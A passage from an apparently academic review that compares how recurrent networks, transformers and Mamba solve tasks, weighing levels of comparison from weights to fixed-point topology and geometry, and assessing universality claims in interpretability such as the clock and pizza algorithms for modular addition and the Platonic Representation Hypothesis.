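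Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues came closer to that question in a 2024 conference abstract, *Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis*. They objected that linearizing only around fixed points, as the 2019 study did, misses the dynamics elsewhere. They applied DSA to five kinds of network (vanilla networks with tanh, with ReLU and in a scaled version, plus LSTMs and GRUs) on six tasks, but the results they report concern differences between tasks. Most pairs of tasks produced separable dynamics even before training, so the inputs alone were enough to tell them apart. Training increased the separation for some pairs and reduced it for others. When two tasks shared components, the separation depended largely on the initial weights.

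Guilhot and colleagues also tested more than one architecture. Vanilla networks and GRUs each showed the expected order of DSA distances, but Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, did not. Most groups of Mamba models, including untrained ones, were about equally far from the directly trained models, but a group that could change only its input weights was further away. Guilhot and colleagues suspect that Mamba's recurrent dynamics are rich enough at the start that training mostly adjusts the layers after them. They compared only networks with the same hyperparameters, because the 2019 study had shown how strongly these affect the dynamics, so they too report no distance between a vanilla network and a GRU.

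That distance may well be large on integration tasks, where vanilla networks had one eigenvalue near 1 and gated networks had many, because DSA is sensitive to eigenvalues. In a ten-dimensional example, a system with one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0 is at a distance of 3 from a system with ten eigenvalues of 1, although both can hold a running sum. The measured distance could be much smaller, because DSA is fitted to the activity a network produces on its trials, and a gated network's extra slow modes may contribute little to that activity.

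## Choosing the level at which two networks are compared

When a vanilla network and a GRU both integrate well, they look alike if we check for a line attractor but different if we count their slow modes. Most of the tasks produce some disagreement like this between levels of description. The table lists the results by task and level. An asterisk marks a comparison among vanilla networks only.

| Task | Weights | Geometry | Linearized dynamics | Fixed-point topology | Slow manifold | New inputs |
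|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | different* | different | not tested | shared | not tested | partly shared* |
| Sine wave generation | different* | different | partly shared | shared | not tested | partly shared* |
| Context-dependent integration | not tested | different | partly shared | partly shared | shared | partly shared* |
| Interval reproduction | not tested | different* | not tested | partly shared | not tested | different |
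| Interval discrimination | not tested | different* | not tested | partly shared* | not tested | different* |
| Delayed discrimination | different* | different* | not tested | partly shared* | not tested | different* |
| Remembering an angle | not tested | not tested | not tested | different | shared | different* |

The topology column is based on Turner and colleagues' graphs for the two interval tasks and delayed discrimination. These graphs also include limit cycles and the paths between inputs.

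No single study fills a whole row of the table. The 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not test its networks' outputs outside the training conditions, so the table has only one comparison of architectures on new inputs, for interval reproduction. The weights column has no comparison of architectures because there is no obvious way to compare a vanilla RNN's one recurrent matrix with a GRU's three or an LSTM's four.

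For the 2019 tasks, "different" in the geometry column refers only to networks with different architectures or activation functions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 vanilla tanh networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On integration and three-bit memory, a linear map could predict any of these networks' activity almost perfectly from any other's.

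Ordinary training leads networks to a shared solution, but the task does not require it. Qian and Pehlevan attribute the uniformity to simplicity bias. To get around this bias, they trained more networks with a penalty on how well their activity linearly predicted that of an ordinary network. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that the readout uses. One of these networks integrated without moving along a line attractor. Another stored three bits without a stable fixed point for any of them, and a third stored an angle in a direction that rotated during the delay.

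### What each comparison ignores

Every level amounts to a rule for counting two networks as the same, and each rule ignores certain changes:

| Comparison | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| Weight distance | renumbering the units |
| DSA | rotating or reflecting the states |
| CKA | rotating or reflecting the states, or scaling them all by one factor |
| SVCCA | any invertible linear map of the components it keeps |
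| Eigenvalues at fixed points | any smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse |
| Fixed-point topology | any continuous relabelling |
| Slow manifold | any smooth relabelling, and any change in the slow movement along the manifold |
| Behaviour | anything that leaves the outputs on the tested inputs unchanged |

The weight distance that Huang and colleagues used is in one respect too strict. Suppose we reverse the sign of one tanh unit's activity, along with its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights except its connection to itself. The outputs stay exactly the same, because tanh is symmetric around 0. In a network of two units, this could turn the recurrent matrix on the left into the one on the right:

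$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Renumbering the units cannot undo this, so the distance between the two matrices is 2.83, nearly as large as the norm of either one (3.16). A network of 128 units has $2^{128}$ such copies for every ordering of its units.

The same distance can also miss differences in behavior, because it covers only the recurrent weights. A pulse of −1 leaves the bit unchanged in the one-bit unit with an input weight of 1 but flips it in the version with an input weight of 3. Their recurrent weights are identical, so the distance between them is 0.

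Renumbering units is a special case of rotating or reflecting the states, which is a special case of applying an invertible linear map, and every invertible linear map is a continuous relabelling. Two networks that match under one of these transformations therefore also match under the more general ones. This pattern does not extend to all the levels of comparison, because the geometric measures use only the states that a network visits. Networks with identical geometry can have different dynamics away from those states.

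Slow manifolds do not fit into the ordering of levels either. The rings with 3 and 12 attractors share a slow manifold but have different fixed points. Conversely, a unit that retains 99.9% of its state at each step is topologically conjugate to one that retains 50%, but only the first can integrate over a trial. A strict comparison of fixed points would put these two units in the same class. The 2019 study avoided this problem by counting slow points as fixed points.

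### The two extremes

If we compare only the outputs on training data, all successful networks agree, because researchers selected them for low error. We therefore can't learn how the networks work from this agreement.

If we compare networks by their weights, almost no two match, even with the same architecture and training settings. The weights specify a network completely, but listing them doesn't explain its responses. A 128-unit vanilla network has 16,384 recurrent weights, and the only way to predict a response from that list is to run the network.

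### Predictive use as a criterion

A better way to choose is to start from what one wants to know about the networks, and to use the coarsest description that still predicts it. Write $D(N)$ for the description of a network $N$ and $Q(N)$ for the answer to the question. The description is fine enough if

$$D(N_1) = D(N_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad Q(N_1) \approx Q(N_2)$$

for all the networks under consideration. Of the descriptions that pass, the coarsest is the one that puts the most networks into the same class. Any finer description would report differences that don't matter for the question, and one that fails the test would report agreement that breaks down when someone relies on it.

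The criterion has a trivial solution, because the coarsest description that predicts a network's recovery time is the recovery time itself. We therefore also require that we can obtain the description without running the test whose result it predicts. Ideally, the same description should answer several questions, which is the main attraction of fixed points and slow manifolds.

The criterion also implies that we can't say whether two networks have the same solution until we specify why we are asking. I think this is true of the disputes so far, most of which disappear once both sides say which level they mean. But the criterion helps only if it picks out a definite level for a given, well-specified question.

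### Recovery from noise

The slope at a one-bit memory is enough to determine how quickly the memory recovers from a small disturbance, but topology is too coarse. The gated and ungated one-bit units have the same fixed points in the same arrangement, yet the slope at the memories is 0.83 in the gated unit and 0.17 in the ungated one. A disturbance therefore takes 13 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size in the gated unit and 2 steps in the ungated one.

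With more units, even the eigenvalues can be too coarse. Consider two linear systems with these Jacobians:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both systems have eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, and a linear map turns one into the other. In the left system, every disturbance of size 1 shrinks below 0.1 within four steps. In the right system, a disturbance of size 1 to the second unit first grows to about 4 and takes nine steps to fall below 0.1.

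Noise acts on the units themselves, so a change of coordinates that stretches the states also changes how large a given disturbance is. We can predict how fast a disturbance eventually fades from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, but to predict how long a network takes to recover from noise of a known size, we need the whole Jacobian, up to a rotation.

Godara and colleagues argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance supports a clear conclusion about whether two systems perform the same computation. They are right if "same computation" means topological conjugacy. But the two systems above are conjugate and respond very differently to noise, so even a perfect test of conjugacy would be a poor guide to recovery time. A measure that ignores only rotations is better suited to this question.

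### Longer delays

The maximum speed along the slow ring bounds a network's error in recalling an angle after a short delay. After delays much longer than any in training, the fixed points on the ring matter more. Ságodi and colleagues calculate the largest possible long-run error from the distances between neighbouring fixed points. For a limit cycle, the largest error is always 180 degrees.

The topology is still not enough to predict the average error. The ring with attractors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees has an average error of 30 degrees in the long run. If its attractors instead sit at 0, 20 and 40 degrees and its saddles at 10, 30 and 200 degrees, three attractors still alternate with three saddles, but the average error rises to 72 degrees and the network retains 1.25 bits about the angle instead of 1.58. The coarsest adequate description must therefore include the angles that the readout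 assigns to the fixed points.

For intermediate delays, one needs to know the speed at every point of the ring. So the right level for comparing the memory of two networks depends on how long they have to remember.

These examples are small enough to solve by hand, and trained networks are less cooperative. In the integrating networks that Turner and colleagues tested on unfamiliar inputs, the errors hardly correlated with five properties of the linearized dynamics:

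- how many dimensions the response to noise occupied
- how well one could decode an input from three steps earlier
- the size of the leading left eigenvector
- how closely the input weights aligned with the line attractor
- the size of the second-largest eigenvalue

But the list leaves out the largest eigenvalue, which sets how fast the stored sum leaks. I expect this eigenvalue to matter more than any of the five on the list when test inputs cancel over time. The result is therefore weak evidence against using linearized dynamics for this question.

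Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks provide a different kind of test because their dynamics are so unusual. On three-bit memory, most of the models performed almost identically across the noise levels and trial lengths tested, even though the penalised ones lacked stable fixed points at the memories. Predicting error in that range therefore didn't require knowing whether the fixed points were stable. The difference in dynamics did matter on the angle task, where one penalised network did significantly better than the ordinary ones when both the noise and the share of the trial spent remembering were high, and significantly worse when that share was low. Qian and Pehlevan describe only one or two penalised networks per task, so we can't tell how typical these results are.

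### "What is a solution?"

Turner and colleagues ask what counts as a solution and complain that researchers who compare networks with brains rarely define the term. They borrow Aristotle's four causes of an object. For a trained network, they suggest, the material cause is its architecture, the formal cause its algorithm or dynamics, the efficient cause the training process, and the final cause, or purpose, the task. They consider only what an experimenter could in principle measure in an animal, and they assign activity during the task to the formal cause and responses to unexpected inputs to the final cause.

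"Purpose" is a slightly odd heading for responses to unexpected inputs, because the training data do not determine what an interval-timing network is meant to do when the interval is twice as long as any it has seen. The experimenter has an answer in mind, but nothing in training distinguished networks that would give it from networks that wouldn't.

They also liken networks with identical outputs but different activity to multiple realizability, an idea from the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that an octopus and a human might both be in pain although their brains are very different, so pain can't be one type of brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that such arguments describe the mental state coarsely and the brain state finely. They argued that much of the apparent variety would disappear if we described both with the same precision.

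The networks that remember an angle illustrate this objection. If we describe the task coarsely, as remembering an angle, and the dynamics finely, as a list of fixed points, the memory seems to have dozens of realizations. If we instead describe the dynamics as a slow ring, most of the networks have the same dynamics. Multiple realizability therefore depends on how finely we describe the dynamics, so it isn't a plain fact about the networks that an experiment could confirm. The criterion of predictive use gives us a reason to prefer one description over another.

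Neuroscientists usually approach such questions with David Marr's levels of analysis, from his 1982 book *Vision*. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. For an integrating network, the three levels would be the running sum, the storage of that sum along slow modes, and the particular weights and gates.

Marr's levels are too coarse to settle whether vanilla and gated networks work alike. Geometry, linearized dynamics, fixed points and slow manifolds all belong to the middle level, so the main contrast in the 2019 study lies within one level. Under Marr's definitions, the difference between integrating with one slow mode and with many could be one of algorithm or of implementation, so the definitions don't establish that the networks share an algorithm and differ in implementation.

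A comparison of fixed points leaves out part of Marr's middle level. Marr stressed that a representation makes some information easy to use and other information hard to use. For example, the binary numeral 1000000 is obviously a power of two, but seeing that "64" is one takes some arithmetic.

### The case for geometry

The geometry of a network's hidden states can likewise make information easy or hard to use, which is the best reason to care about geometry for its own sake. Suppose a network stores two bits in four attractors at the corners of a square, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. A linear readout can decode either bit but not whether the two bits differ, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

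Now bend the plane into a surface in three dimensions by giving each state $(x, y)$ a third coordinate $xy$. The four attractors become the corners of a tetrahedron:

$$(1, 1, 1), \quad (1, -1, -1), \quad (-1, 1, -1), \quad (-1, -1, 1)$$

The bending is a continuous relabelling, so it preserves the fixed points and the routes between them on the surface. But the third coordinate is −1 exactly when the bits differ, so a linear readout can now detect whether they do. The second network could learn this new task by training only its readout, whereas the first would have to change its recurrent weights or gain a nonlinear readout.

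For this question, the criterion of predictive use selects geometry, and even a particular kind of geometry. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the matrices of hidden states of two networks, with a row for each input, and suppose that $Y = XM$ for some invertible matrix $M$. Any readout $w$ from the second network then gives

$$Yw = X(Mw)$$

so the readout $Mw$ from the first network produces the same output. Two networks related by an invertible linear map therefore offer exactly the same information to a linear readout. This is the set of changes that SVCCA ignores, apart from the small components it drops. With noise in the states, the size of a component matters too, because a weak signal is harder to read, and a measure such as CKA that gives more weight to large components may be more suitable.

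Qian and Pehlevan found a difference of this kind in trained networks. On context-dependent integration, a linear decoder could identify the relevant stream from an ordinary network's activity. For their first penalised network, and to a lesser extent for the second, the decoder needed nonlinear features to reach similar accuracy. Both kinds of network use the context to select their input, but another circuit with a linear readout would recover the context far more easily from an ordinary network. The ordinary networks' stable linear coding also agrees with recordings from animals performing similar tasks, so geometry can help researchers choose between models of the brain.

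Some neuroscientists go further and treat geometry as a main way to identify the computation. In their review *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) characterise activity by its geometry and modularity and relate both to what a network computes. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) argues that in timing tasks, the shape of a population's trajectories reflects the computation the task requires. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it should be treated with caution because trained and untrained networks were similar in the 2019 study.

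A single geometric score can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose one network has a single component of variance 1, and another has the same component plus an unrelated one of variance 9. Their CKA is only 0.11, although the second network contains everything in the first. Qian and Pehlevan avoided CKA as a penalty because training could have lowered it by adding large, irrelevant activity to the usual solution. They instead penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the old one's, because extra activity can't reduce that predictability.

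The 2019 study did not test whether the differences in geometry between architectures affect what a readout can learn. One could test this by holding the recurrent weights of its three-bit networks fixed and training a new linear readout to report whether the first two bits differ. No linear readout can do this if the memories lie at the corners of a cube or any slanted box. Any success would have to come from the ways an architecture's states depart from that shape, which are among the differences that SVCCA can detect.

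## What the results mean for claims of universality in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained neural networks compute. They usually study one network at a time, so they need to know whether a finding about one network will hold for others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claims that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which researchers now call the universality hypothesis. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to something meaningful, such as a curve in an image. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

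Olah and colleagues called the universality hypothesis "deliberately speculative". They had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, but did not know whether such low-level features were the exception or the rule. If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could catalogue features once, in a kind of periodic table, and recognise them in each new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to study a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. It could also be partly true, with some lessons carrying over between models and others not. Evidence since 2020 mostly supports this middle case, but studies disagree about which lessons carry over, partly because they compare networks at different levels.

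### Modular addition: a shared family of algorithms

The closest parallel to the recurrent-network studies comes from modular addition, where a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder of $a + b$ after division by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks can learn the task perfectly, and its mathematics is well understood.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, treated modular addition as one case of a larger family of tasks, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. Another case is to apply one reordering of five objects after another. They trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and simpler layered networks on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and proposed that all of them use the same algorithm:

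1. Turn each input into a matrix.
2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. Score every possible answer by how well its own matrix matches the product.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations. At a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes a rotation by $2\pi k a/p$, and the score of a candidate answer $c$ is proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct.

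As a control, they removed parts of the activity the algorithm should need. In one network trained on reorderings, this raised the cross-entropy loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 that random guessing would give. Removing the parts the algorithm does not use made no difference.

Across 50 training runs on the same group, networks learned different sets and numbers of matrices depending on the seed. Transformers consistently learned fewer matrices than the simpler networks. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong universality, where the same features and circuits form in every network, from weak universality, where networks share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

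Even the weak form of universality has been disputed. Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and described a different algorithm, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In Stander and colleagues' account, the networks sort the group's elements into cosets, equal-sized classes such as the even and odd numbers on a 12-hour clock. Removing part of a network's activity can show that the network depends on it, but not that the network uses it to multiply matrices.

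### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two algorithms within modular addition itself. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs. In the "pizza" algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. These are the midpoints for four pairs that add up to 1 on a 12-hour clock, with 0 at 0° and 1 at 30°:

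| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 9 and 4 | 195° | 0.26 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle of either direction along it gives 30°, the position of 1. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre. For example, 3 and 9 (sum 0) have the same midpoint as 4 and 10 (sum 2), so the network needs further circles, with other frequencies, to tell them apart.

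The pizza algorithm therefore gives a correct answer a lower score when the inputs are far apart on the circle, while the clock algorithm does not. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the networks with a measure that is near 0 if the distance between the inputs explains the correct answer's score and near 1 if it does not. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network.

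The two examples differed in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. To vary it gradually, they replaced the attention matrix $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the network is a standard transformer, and with $\alpha = 0$ its attention no longer depends on the input. Networks with a low $\alpha$ mostly learned the pizza and those with a high $\alpha$ the clock. In wider networks the switch came at a higher $\alpha$. This is a cleaner test of architecture than comparing a vanilla RNN with an LSTM, because only one number changes.

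But the main plots include only networks that arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. According to the appendix, only 34% of the trained one-layer transformers did this, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Later readers can easily miss this. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" and cites the clock and pizza study as evidence. The cut-off was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been nearly circular, but about two thirds of even the one-layer networks failed it, which is too many to call the arrangement a regularity in that study.

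### Later attempts to unify the algorithms

McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network acts like a divisor, but narrows down the answer only approximately.

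The clock's total scores for $p = 59$ show why several frequencies help. With a frequency of 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could change the output. With the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer only 1.94. The gap is larger because a wrong answer close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

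McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $p$, and it did in the networks they trained. When they replaced the neurons' responses with fitted waves, the networks kept their full accuracy over a wide range of training settings. So the abstract algorithm is specific enough that not every network would fit it. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding of the inputs learned about $p/2$ frequencies, or 29 for $p = 59$, while the others learned a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

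Several of the same researchers later went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock does not occur naturally at all. Their argument starts from the finding that a neuron in the first layer after attention responds with a sum of two waves, one for each input. Write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the inputs' angles. If both waves have the same phase $\phi$, then

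$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)$$

The neuron depends on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets, whatever its phase. These sums are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so all the neurons of one frequency together trace out a flat disc. If the phases for $a$ and $b$ are unrelated, the neurons trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions.

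They then examined the trained networks that Zhong's group had published. In both the pizza and the clock network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a frequency's first-layer activity, as expected for a disc. They used two simple networks as references. As predicted, the one that adds the inputs' positions produced a disc, and the one that places them side by side produced a torus.

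This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer are alike in that layer. But networks can share a disc in one layer and use it differently in the next, so this does not explain why Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between the inputs affected the final score much more in one kind than in the other.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also conclude that all the architectures they studied "universally make use of the same class of manifolds". That class contains both discs and tori, which are not topologically equivalent because only the torus has holes. The difference also matters for the task, because a torus keeps apart the opposite pairs that a disc merges at its centre. Whether the architectures agree therefore depends on whether we compare them by this broad class or by topology.

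*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tested whether the choice of activation function matters by replacing ReLU in trained two-layer networks with a range of other functions. The networks still performed perfectly. In recurrent networks, by contrast, tanh and ReLU led to different ways of ignoring an irrelevant stimulus. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the recurrent networks were trained with different activation functions, whereas the two-layer networks had theirs swapped after training.

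### Modular arithmetic in recurrent networks

*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* studies 90 ungated networks of 100 units each, trained to report whether the sum of three numbers is divisible by 3. The numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, arrive as pulses at random times, and the network reports its answer at the end of the trial. The networks span two activation functions, three time constants, three noise levels and five seeds.

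Some networks learned a phase code. Their state circulates on a limit cycle, and each pulse moves it forwards or backwards by nearly the same angle, regardless of when the pulse arrives. This is much like the clock algorithm, which also represents numbers as angles and adds them. Other networks moved between fixed points arranged in a hexagon, in a grid or along a line, and one oscillated quickly and ended its trials in nine clusters instead of three. The paper does not report how common each type was.

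The variety of solutions is less surprising given the task. Three numbers of at most 2 add up to at most 6, so a network can count to 6 along a line and never has to wrap around. The output is also scored only at the end of the trial, as in the timing tasks of Turner and colleagues. Longer sequences would distinguish these solutions, because a hexagon that the state goes around once for every 6 should keep working, while a line that ends at 6 would be too short.

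### Features and circuits in language models

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Transformers with Mamba. Mamba carries a state from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next, as a recurrent network does, while a Transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly. Because of this difference, the comparison is the nearest equivalent in language models to comparing the update rules of recurrent networks.

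Wang and colleagues compared the features and circuits of Mamba and a Transformer. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and found that most features were similar in the two models. They also studied the circuit for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Harry Potter" has appeared and "Harry" comes up again, the model predicts "Potter". Mamba's induction circuit had a structure analogous to the Transformer's, except that Mamba writes the information about a token into its state one position later, which they call the "Off-by-One motif".

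To judge how much the architecture matters, we would want to compare the similarity between Mamba and a Transformer with the similarity between two Transformers trained from different seeds. If the two scores were equal, changing the architecture would add nothing to the ordinary variation between training runs.

Newer work on circuits gives mixed results. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* describes interventions on Transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Models in the Qwen family had a consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads write the signal the task needs. In other families the same information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All these models are Transformers, so similar behaviour and architecture did not guarantee a similar circuit. Models in one family usually also share training data and methods, which could explain much of the agreement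 within Qwen.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports more agreement, this time between vision models. For each pair of models, the researchers trained a tool to find features that both use when they recognise a class such as "rabbit". A few hundred shared features were enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. But other features might also be enough to produce the right answer, so the two models could still differ greatly elsewhere.

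### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. The evidence came mostly from similarity scores, which rose with model size. The hypothesis is about representational geometry, in which recurrent networks with different architectures differed most.

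Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise these scores. Suppose we record two models with $d$ units each on $n$ inputs, and every unit is independent noise. Linear CKA should be 0, but it comes out near

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models whose activity is pure noise would have a similarity score of 0.43 if each has 768 units and 0.80 if each has 4,096. The bias is usually smaller for real activity, but it still grows with the number of units. It should be minor for the recurrent networks in the earlier sections, which have at most 256 units, as long as the researchers used many thousands of test states.

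Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5.

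Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which input in one model corresponds to which in the other, recomputed the score each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled data usually produce. Where a study had picked the best pair of layers, they repeated that selection on the shuffled data. After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Inputs that were close together in one model still tended to be close in another, even between image and text models, but the distances between neighbours did not converge.

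*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accepts this result but questions what the contrast means. Unlike the global measures, the neighbour measures use only nearby inputs, and they compare which inputs are neighbours, not how far away they are. Either difference could explain why one kind of agreement survives and the other does not.

Shuffling also rules out only one kind of spurious similarity. If two networks are alike only because they receive the same inputs, shuffling still brings their score close to 0, so the similarity looks genuine. Untrained networks are therefore still needed as a baseline, as they were for the recurrent networks.

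### How to make and test a claim of universality

A claim of universality means little unless it specifies which networks were compared and at what level. For example, a tool built for one model may not work on another, even if the two share an algorithm. A linear probe reads a property off a model's activity, and a linear map can transfer it to another model only if the relevant geometry matches. Predicting how a model will fail on very long inputs requires knowing its dynamics. As with recurrent networks, the level of comparison should depend on the intended use.

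Researchers should also report every network they left out, broken down by architecture, because the fraction that passes a filter is itself a result when the filter selects for the property being studied. Maheswaranathan and colleagues dropped only a few networks, but even that left some doubt about their result. Zhong's group dropped far more, but their appendix gives the numbers and plots the excluded one-layer networks.

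A claim based on one task can fail on another. Recurrent networks shared their fixed points on three-bit memory and integration but not on the timing tasks, so testing only the first two would have led to the wrong general conclusion. The modular-addition studies also cover a narrow range of tasks. McCracken and colleagues expect coset-like circuits in networks trained on any group, but they acknowledge that they have not tested the groups between the simplest ones and the permutation groups. In language models, induction is only one ability, and its circuit might be more uniform than most because the task is so simple and useful.

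Unlike recurrent tasks, modular addition also gives researchers no way to test a network beyond the range it was trained on. With $p = 59$ there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Researchers can withhold some of them from training, but none is equivalent to an interval twice as long as any the network has seen. Networks that would handle unfamiliar inputs differently may therefore look identical. Language models do meet unfamiliar inputs, and a comparison of Mamba with a Transformer could use them. Mamba has to keep the first "Harry Potter" in its state until "Harry" returns, so its induction would probably weaken over long gaps, while a Transformer's need not, even if their circuits match on short texts.

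Networks can also agree because of how they are trained rather than because of the task. The simplicity bias of recurrent networks is one example. One way to check would be to penalise a network when its solution resembles the usual one, though this would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

Language models are only partly analogous to these recurrent networks. The networks in the 2019 study were small and handled one to three variables at a time, so researchers could describe most of what they did with a few fixed points. A language model has to represent a very large number of things at once, so it is probably more useful to ask which of its features and circuits recur in other models, and what fraction do, than whether its whole solution is the same. Fixed-point analysis also does not transfer directly, because a Transformer has no single hidden state that it updates from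 one token to the next, and its input is almost never constant when it processes text.

It is also unclear whether scale should make networks' solutions more or less alike. Harder tasks made the dynamics of small recurrent networks more alike, which would favour universality in large models. But the same tasks made their weights less alike, and large models have far more capacity to hold several solutions at once. We can learn from the recurrent studies which mistakes are easy to make when comparing networks, but not how similar two language models are.
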